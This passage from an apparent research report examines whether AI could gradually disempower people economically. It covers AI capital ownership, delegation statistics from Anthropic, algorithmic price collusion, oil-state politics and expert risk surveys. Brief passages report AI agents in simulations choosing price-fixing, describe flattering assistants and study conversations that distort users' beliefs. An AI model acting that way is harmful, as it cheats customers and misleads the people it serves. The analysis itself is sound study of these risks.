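Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the stock of AI hardware, adjusted for quality, rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They also estimate that the price of a given amount of AI computing fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 percent a year. Even if the whole stock had earned the 33 percent a year that Albrecht thought fast-ageing hardware might require, its income would have been about $200 billion, less than 1 percent of national output. AI companies own more than hardware and have built a great deal since, but AI was too small in 2024 to explain much of an 11-point fall in the labour share. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, dates the record low to a time "before the AI boom even begins". Investment was already enormous by then, so the phrase is too strong in that respect,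 but it fits what is known about AI's effect on pay.

### Who owns AI capital

A few companies control most of the equipment and the best models. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 percent of the world cloud computing market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest public models. Some of these companies also own stakes in others. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

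The price of computing has fallen 97 percent even with few sellers, so customers can receive much of the benefit in a concentrated market. But the largest customers for chips are the cloud and model companies themselves, and whether they pass the saving on depends on how hard they compete.

The companies' profits belong to their shareholders, who are disproportionately rich. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for US ownership of public shares at well over 0.9, far above the figure for wealth as a whole. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. According to the Federal Reserve's household accounts for 2025, the wealthiest tenth of households held about 87 percent of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held about 1 percent. If AI companies paid an extra $100 billion in dividends to American households in these proportions, a household in the top tenth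 would receive about $6,600 on average and one in the poorer half about $15.

Pension savings spread ownership more widely. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated that retirement accounts held about 30 percent of US company shares in 2019, and foreign investors about 40 percent. A nurse with a retirement account may therefore own a little of Nvidia and, through Microsoft, a little of OpenAI. But traditional pensions promise a fixed payment, so higher profits mostly help the employers who fund them.

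Trammell and Patel also report that the share of US corporate capital in private companies closed to small savers rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by 2025. They attribute the trend to the growing importance of technology whose value outsiders cannot judge. A company can show its methods to a large investor in confidence, but explaining them to the public would help its competitors. AI might reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value, but Trammell and Patel doubt that small savers' returns will fully catch up with those of the rich.

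People who own shares through a fund have very little control over the companies. The fund's managers usually cast the votes, and some founders hold special shares with extra votes. Savers receive part of the profit but have no practical say in what Nvidia makes or how OpenAI trains its models.

### Operators or AI systems

The ownership data are more consistent with control by the companies that operate AI systems than with control by the systems themselves. Identifiable companies own the chips, decide who may use the models and collect the revenue, and people own those companies. The labour share supports only the weaker conclusion that business owners in general have gained relative to workers since 2000. Most of those owners do not run AI systems. For example, a supermarket chain that raises its prices faster than its wages contributes to the same trend.

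None of these statistics could reveal control by AI systems, even if it existed. National accounts assign all income to households, companies, governments or foreigners, with no category for machines that earn or own. The official US accounts do not even have a separate series for AI hardware, so Luduvice and Pinheiro had to construct one. If an AI agent chose a company's products, set its prices and invested its earnings, the accounts would still record the profit as the company's, as they would under a human manager.

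## How many economic decisions people have already handed over

Evidence about delegation comes mainly from AI companies' usage records and from markets where software has set prices or traded shares for years. In some of those markets, money moved from customers to operators, which is relevant to the transfer of ownership. People also tried to take back control, which is relevant to lock-in.

### Advice, approval and action without approval

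A landlord who uses software to set rents can delegate the decision to different degrees.

| | What the software does | What is left to the landlord | How control can still slip away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests a rent of $1,950 | Weighing the suggestion and deciding | The landlord stops questioning it |
| Action with approval | Prepares the new rent and applies it once the landlord agrees | A veto | The landlord approves out of habit |
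| Action without approval | Changes rents overnight within set limits | Setting the limits, watching the results, stopping the software | Nobody watches, or stopping costs too much |

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) divides the range more finely, into five levels. At the middle level, people supervise agents and can interrupt them and undo their actions. Above that level, people control agents mainly through rules set in advance.

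The formal level of autonomy can mislead, since a landlord who accepts every suggestion has delegated as much as one who lets the software act alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, and in August 2026 an automated check replaced human approval as the default on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

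### What people hand over to Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into joint work and automated work. In joint work, people learn from Claude, revise a draft with it or have it check something. In automated work, Claude does the task with little input. People hand over most automated tasks whole, such as translating a document, and in the rest they send the result back with corrections. The table shows the shares of conversations on the Claude.ai website, from Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (January 2026).

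| | Joint work | Automated work | Tasks handed over whole (part of automated work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Delegation of tasks to Claude rose for much of 2025 and then fell back. Anthropic suggests new features such as memory and file creation may have encouraged people to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over. Collaboration with Claude grew slightly again by February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026).

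Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it than website users do. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of this business use was automated, compared with about half of use on the website. The business figure had dropped sharply by February 2026. But by then much of the traffic came from Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests, so the drop may not mean that businesses took work back.

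The June edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026) compares products rather than giving an overall split. It finds that people leave more to Claude's judgement in Claude Code than in chat or in Cowork, an agent for office work. The difference averages 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of it comes from people delegating more of the same tasks. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. Delegation can therefore increase because people switch products, even if the split on the website barely changes.

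Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This is consistent with the 80,000 Hours account, in which early adopters feel no loss of control, but it is also consistent with nothing going wrong.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. People mostly set the goals, but the method can matter just as much. In the vending simulations, people set the goal of making money, and the agents chose price-fixing to reach it.

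People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

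Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex work (67 percent) than for the simplest (87 percent), so people seem to supervise less when mistakes are harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect most of the underlying data because of privacy rules.

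On these records, the users are mostly in control. They choose the goals, can usually step in, and can stop using the product.

### Delegating personal judgement

People can also lose control of decisions they formally make themselves. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Delegation alone doesn't count, so a customer who wants renewable power and lets an agent find it is not disempowered. The same customer would be disempowered if they ended up with coal power because the agent misdescribed the tariff.

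Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Conversations seldom reveal what a person values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe risk was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent in those about software development.

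Evidence of actual harm was even rarer. About 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, and 0.018 percent that a user had acted against their own values. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking an AI system's advice may never return to say so.

The trend comes from a different set of data, conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common in that period, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, which gives some support to Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer flattering assistants.

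Most of the risk concerned private life, so the study is weak evidence about control of the economy. It does show that people can approve a decision that doesn't reflect what they want.

### What usage records cannot show about firms

Conversation logs reveal little about how a company makes decisions. Anthropic sees only its own models' traffic, not what customers do with the results. An agent that seems to act alone may send its work to a human reviewer, and an employee who seems to be working with Claude may paste its answer into a contract unread. A request to rename a file counts as much as a request to set prices in a thousand shops. The logs also can't show whether a company could still do the work without AI. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that comparable company data on delegated tasks and human override are not yet available globally.

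Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company that has reorganised may find it harder to go back than one that has only bought a subscription. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 MIT study of more than 20 companies, in which workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this shift, but it doesn't show whether supervisors can keep up.

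Anthropic's employees are struggling to keep up with their AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. The agents still depend on people, but each delay gives the company a reason to reduce that dependence. As an AI developer, Anthropic is an extreme case, and most firms delegate far less.

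### Petrol prices in Germany

Companies let software set prices long before language models could. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They had no list of adopters, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals.

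Adoption raised profit margins by about 9 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and did not rise if only one did. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation. Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, which would fit programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, as Calvano's did in the laboratory. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software and did not prove that it colluded.

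Station owners gained at drivers' expense. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 percent increase would add about €1.10 to a 50-litre tank. The owners stayed in control because they could switch the software off, but higher profits gave them little reason to. Drivers could only buy elsewhere, which doesn't help much if the other local station uses similar software.

### Rents and RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords could reject the recommendations, but former employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of them. ProPublica reported in 2022 that legal experts thought the software could lead to cartel-like behaviour. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, alleging that the company used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents.

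RealPage and the government agreed to a settlement in November 2025 (Rico, 2025). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the terms. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train it on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the deal in May 2026, although its summary calls the approval preliminary.

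Renters brought a separate case against RealPage and many landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a federal court had approved a settlement of nearly $360 million. It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. In 2024 the Biden White House, whose Justice Department had brought the federal case, estimated that pricing algorithms cost US renters $3.8 billion in 2023. If that is roughly right, the settlement equals less than a tenth of renters' losses for that year.

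If the allegations are true, landlords and RealPage gained at renters' expense. People regained partial control through the courts more than three years after the investigation. The settlement restricts the data behind the recommendations, but landlords can still follow them. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, tells landlords that they can continue mostly as before. Some state governments want more, and in September a group of them told the court that the federal settlement does not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

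### The flash crash and trading halts

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, people regained control within minutes. US regulators later found that an investment company's program had been selling 75,000 futures contracts on the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion, at a speed tied to trading volume and regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

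An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below their level shortly before the crash. The other trades stood, so someone who had sold a share at half its earlier price took a loss, and the buyer gained. No one was in control during the crash, since each program followed its own operator's instructions.

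Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for any large company's share that moved 10 percent within five minutes, and later added price limits. They also tightened the rules for halting the whole market, and trading stopped under those rules four times in March 2020. Halts also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what many funds were worth.

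Trading halts work because they apply to every firm, so none loses business to a rival by stopping. Exchanges could also stop trading without cutting off anything people need from hour to hour. Stopping the software that runs a power grid or a hospital would be much harder.

### Purchases and payments by AI agents

Reliable figures on what AI agents buy are scarce. Anthropic's study is among the better sources, though it counts agents' actions rather than money. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no more than a few percent each were in finance and e-commerce. Some agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency on their own, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled their share of business traffic. That category includes agents that only inform human traders,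 and Anthropic did not publish the starting share.

The best-documented purchases by AI agents come from small trials such as Anthropic's Project Deal. These trials show that agents can complete purchases, but they do not measure how often agents do so in ordinary commerce.

Companies that sell AI services publish much larger numbers. Salesforce, a business software company, said that AI and agents influenced $67 billion of online sales in the week around Black Friday 2025, or 20 percent of orders. That figure includes sales in which a shop's software recommended a product. The consulting firm McKinsey forecast in October 2025 that agents could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030. If someone asks a chatbot about running shoes, follows a link and buys a pair, AI has influenced the sale only by giving advice. A useful statistic on decisions handed over would count purchases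 in which an agent chose the product and paid without asking the customer.

### Signs that delegation is becoming hard to reverse

Computers make most stock market trades, but exchanges can still stop them, so the amount of delegation is a poor guide to lock-in. Kulveit and colleagues also left open what level of their proposed measures should prompt action, as EconoTimes points out. Evidence on the following points would show more directly whether people could still go back:

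- The share of AI decisions that someone has both the time and the skill to check. Anthropic's staff, who would need half a week to read their agents' output, may be an early warning.
- The number of people who can still do the work themselves. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warned in August 2026 that long periods of automation may erode the skills that supervisors need.
- The cost of going back. A company could run a department without AI for a week each year and record the lost output, the errors and the customers who leave. A cost that rises every year would be a bad sign.
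- What happens to firms that overrule their AI systems. If they regularly lose customers to firms that don't, their right to overrule is worth little.
- Court orders and laws that companies cannot obey without interrupting something essential, such as food deliveries, payments or electricity.

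## What oil states show about governments that do not need their citizens' work

Some governments already live on income that few of their citizens help to produce, although no country has handed most of its work to AI. Political scientists call countries with such governments rentier states, where rent means income far above the cost of production, such as the money from a barrel of oil that sells for many times what it cost to pump. Governments that live on oil need their citizens less as workers and taxpayers, and governments that lived on taxes from AI companies might need them even less. Oil states therefore provide evidence about whether rulers share such income, which is relevant to the transfer of ownership, and whether citizens can still replace those rulers, which is relevant to lock-in.

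### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make this comparison in the most detail. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies offer free meals because programmers could otherwise leave for a competitor. AI that replaced workers would remove the financial reason, since the state would tax AI companies instead. Drago and Laine apply this even to jobs that people want humans to do. Most parents might prefer a human teacher, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to fund the school.

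The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth, more corruption and less democracy than others. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run the industry, the army and the civil service. They don't think it is inevitable. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also describes AI concentrating the world economy and breaking democratic institutions, but treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very severe outcome.

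Under this argument, the second reason still holds, at least at first, and the history of oil states offers some evidence of how long it lasts.

### Whether oil holds back democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted a country's democracy score five years later. Scores ran from 0 to 10. The test allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many more people and pays them directly.

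Ross considered three explanations. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in government. It also pays for soldiers and police. And it makes a country richer without the education and skilled jobs that strengthen citizens elsewhere. When Ross controlled for reliance on ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent. Controlling for military spending lowered it by 6 percent. These checks are crude, but they suggest that not needing taxpayers explains only part of the pattern.

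The study had weaknesses. Poor countries look more dependent on oil than they are, because they use little of their own oil and have small economies. Countries also differ in many ways besides oil. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as geography, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) challenged the claim that oil harms democracy by tracking individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. If the claim were true, they reasoned, a country should become less democratic as its oil income rises. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight seemed to fit this pattern. Nineteen showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

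Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster, so comparing oil states only with their own past misses how democratic they might have become without oil. Andersen and Ross also argued that oil's effect changed when governments seized the industry in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken most of the profits. One estimate they cite puts governments' share of profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s and 98 percent by 1974. Oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as fast.

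This reply is convincing about the change over time, but oil's effect is not large. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984, although they think their method understates oil's influence.

A later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), cites a combined analysis of 29 studies that found that oil harms democracy. It also notes that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic since 1960. The starting date matters because Venezuela, a major oil exporter, became a democracy just before then.

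Smith and Waldner are much more sceptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They argue that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the evidence suffers from survivorship bias. Oil helped some tiny sheikhdoms survive as separate states, while similar ones without oil became parts of larger countries. The data therefore include several small, rich autocracies but not the poor ones that would make a fair comparison. They think oil may even have helped new democracies last in some regions.

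Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, help explain why the results vary. They studied what happened to countries when the world price of their main export rose, a price few governments can influence. These windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on the most entrenched autocracies, but made moderately entrenched autocracies more repressive. In Kazakhstan, for example, the president imposed strict new rules on political parties in 2002, after the oil price had doubled in three years. The number of legal parties fell from 19 to eight within a year.

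Researchers disagree about how widespread the resource curse is, but broadly agree that it depends on conditions. The best-supported claim is that oil helps existing autocracies survive. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is mixed. The comparison with AI is therefore more useful for understanding how rulers keep power than how citizens of a democracy might lose it.

### Comfort without influence

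Oil states differ at least as much in how people live as in how they are governed.

| | Politics when the income began | Citizens' material welfare | Citizens' political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Stable democracy, little corruption | Among the highest in the world | Strong |
| Alaska | State within an established democracy | High, with a yearly cash payment | Strong |
| Botswana | New democracy | Much improved, but very unequal | Strong; voters removed the ruling party in 2024 |
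| Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Ruling families | High | Weak |
| Oman | Ruling family | Greatly improved | Weak |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | Very low for most people | Almost none |
| Venezuela | Dictatorship, then democracy from 1958 | Rose, then collapsed | Strong for about four decades, then lost |

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

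Eibl and Hertog say the difference came from threats to the rulers. Oman's sultans faced a left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and the government used welfare to win people over even though it had little economic need for healthy and educated citizens. This supports Drago and Laine's view that people matter to rulers partly because they can threaten them, and counts against the claim that a state neglects anyone whose work it doesn't need.

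The richest Gulf monarchies offer their citizens free health care, well-paid government jobs and no income tax, but little say over how the state is run. This resembles relative disempowerment, while life in Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment. The benefits can also depend on the rulers' budget. When Gulf governments were looking to save money, *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and found that they had clear priorities. Qataris have few ways to make their government follow those priorities. Qatar held its first national election for its advisory council in 2021 and abolished those elections after a referendum in 2024. Also in 2024, the emir of Kuwait suspended the region's most powerful elected parliament for up to four years.

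Most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreign workers, and these economies could not run without them. Yet citizens, whose work matters less, receive the generous benefits, while foreign labourers have almost no political rights and can lose their right to stay. Being needed as a group gives workers little power if an employer can easily replace each of them. Citizenship has protected people better than being needed has, though generous benefits also cost less when citizens are a small minority.

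Alaskans have influence over oil money because they can vote. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and in 2018 voters elected a candidate who promised to restore it. Legislators have still usually approved less than the formula used before the cut would have paid.

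Norway supports the view that institutions have to come before the money. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an effective civil service. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per person by early 2025. Botswana fits this view less well because it was poor and newly independent when it discovered diamonds, but it has held competitive elections ever since. In 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, the party that had governed for 58 years lost and gave up power peacefully.

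Venezuela fits this pattern less well. Its oil industry developed under a dictatorship, and some scholars argue that oil money then helped sustain decades of democracy by letting parties satisfy rival groups without heavy taxes. Democracy weakened under Hugo Chávez from 1999, while rising oil prices gave the government more to spend. After prices fell in 2014, years of mismanagement turned a downturn into an economic collapse. Early democracy therefore improves a country's chances but doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

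### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The importance of earlier institutions is a reason for optimism about established democracies such as the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. Caselli and Tesei found no effect of windfalls on democracies. But hardly any democracy has relied mainly on such income. Norway gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, and most of the rest depends on people's work and spending. Its success shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall, but it doesn't show that a democracy would stay responsive if the work of nearly all its citizens became unnecessary.

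Oil states also still need some workers and soldiers, so they look safer for citizens than a fully automated state would be. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. The Shah had enormous oil revenues but depended on people to produce the oil and defend the government. A fully automated state would not need people for either. Drago and Laine doubt that its rulers would keep buying support as Oman did, because surveillance and autonomous weapons could make rebellion hopeless.

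Oil also can't make decisions, so people controlled the income in every case in the table, whether they were voters, a royal family or a dictator. The comparison is therefore evidence only about control by operators and governments, not about control by AI systems. If AI systems could also pursue goals of their own, the comparison would understate the danger, because rulers of oil states can't lose control to the oil itself. But AI, unlike oil, could also help citizens to organise, check official claims and start businesses. The comparison is too pessimistic in that respect, provided people can use AI that the government doesn't control.

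The amount of money matters too, because AI income could be much larger per person than oil income, and rulers could then keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves. Ross also estimated that a new oil field harms democracy less in a richer country. If a country of 20 million people found a field that earned $10 billion a year, its democracy score would drop by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 at $8,000. Greater wealth makes absolute disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't give people influence, as the Gulf monarchies show.

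Most governments might never receive much AI income. A government can seize the oil wells in its territory, but the leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese and can sell their services from abroad. Other countries could end up like oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profits. Their governments might still want to serve their citizens but have less money to do it, because wages would shrink and AI profits would be taxable elsewhere. For these countries, the comparison with today's oil states overstates how well off citizens would be, but it may understate the prospects for democracy, since a government without a windfall still needs its taxpayers.

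Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. They would see a shift towards the pattern in Norway or Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75 percent of revenue, as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries, so the figure would measure how little a government depends on its citizens' work, not how it treats them.

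## What experts, economists and the public expect

Oil states show what some governments did once they needed their citizens less, but not how likely AI is to put other countries in that position. To estimate that likelihood, researchers have asked people for forecasts, but no major survey includes a question on how likely people are to lose control of the economy gradually while AI systems do as they are told. The closest questions either combine this outcome with extinction or cover only part of it, such as job losses, the labour share or the concentration of power. The answers are therefore mostly relevant to replacement and the transfer of ownership.

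### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

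Someone who answered 5 percent might have been thinking only of a violent takeover, or only of a slow loss of influence. The word "permanent" covers lock-in, but "severe" probably excludes a future in which people live well and have little say.

Grace and colleagues asked another group how likely the same outcome was as a result of human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was higher, at 10 percent, even though a catastrophe can't be more likely from one cause than from any cause. The difference probably comes from the wording.

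Later accounts of the researchers' estimates often leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports their mean estimate of 14.4 percent for the next 100 years as a risk of extinction, but the question also covered disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among attendees at a Harvard event. They had chosen to attend, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, so the result doesn't show that researchers have become more worried.

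### Surveys that separate the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating gradual loss of control from takeover. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons.

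Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18 percent, and from misaligned AI at about 17 percent. With cost-effective safeguards, their estimates fell to 11 and 9 percent. The experts considered control by operators about as dangerous as AI systems with the wrong goals, although the margins of error are wide.

One of the 24 risks, "loss of human agency", resembles gradual disempowerment more closely. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reproduces its definition, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI, but also becoming mentally weaker or merely feeling disempowered. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this risk, with safeguards in place, between 5 and 10 percent.

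These figures depend on a low threshold for catastrophe. An event counted if it caused a financial loss of $100 billion (about 0.3 percent of a year's US output), a million deaths, or comparable damage to institutions. Most versions of the gradual scenario would also take longer than five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It surveyed them in May and June for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert saw a 10 percent chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This forecast does not cover outcomes in which people live comfortably but have no power.

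Two questions in the same survey are relevant to lock-in. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The median expert also saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Many experts therefore expect governments to keep some power over AI companies, even if those governments might become less accountable to voters.

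The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts and found that one of their main concerns was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them (CFR, 2026). This concern is again about those who operate AI systems rather than the systems themselves.

### Economists' forecasts for 2050

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected the most detailed economic forecasts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

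Each person gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. The table shows median forecasts for the United States.

| | Starting figure | Economists, 2050 overall | Economists, 2050 if rapid | AI experts, 2050 if rapid |
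|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy more than doubles by 2050 while the median household's income rises by 24 percent, which is a mild form of relative disempowerment. A labour share of 45 percent is also far above the zero that some economic models predict.

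The forecasts don't fit together well. If workers receive 45 percent of an economy that is 2.3 times as large, their total pay rises by almost 90 percent. Population growth accounts for some of the gap between that and the forecast 24 percent. The rest implies either that high earners would receive most of the extra pay or that people answered each question without checking it against the others.

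The medians also leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full range of forecasts for the rapid scenario and found about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. The labour share may fall sooner than the economists expected. They predicted a drop of about 1.2 points by 2030, and the official measure, which may not be the one they used, fell by about 0.9 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

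The question about wealth covers only households, so it cannot measure ownership by AI systems. The national accounts cannot measure it either. In these forecasts, human owners gain at the expense of people who live on wages.

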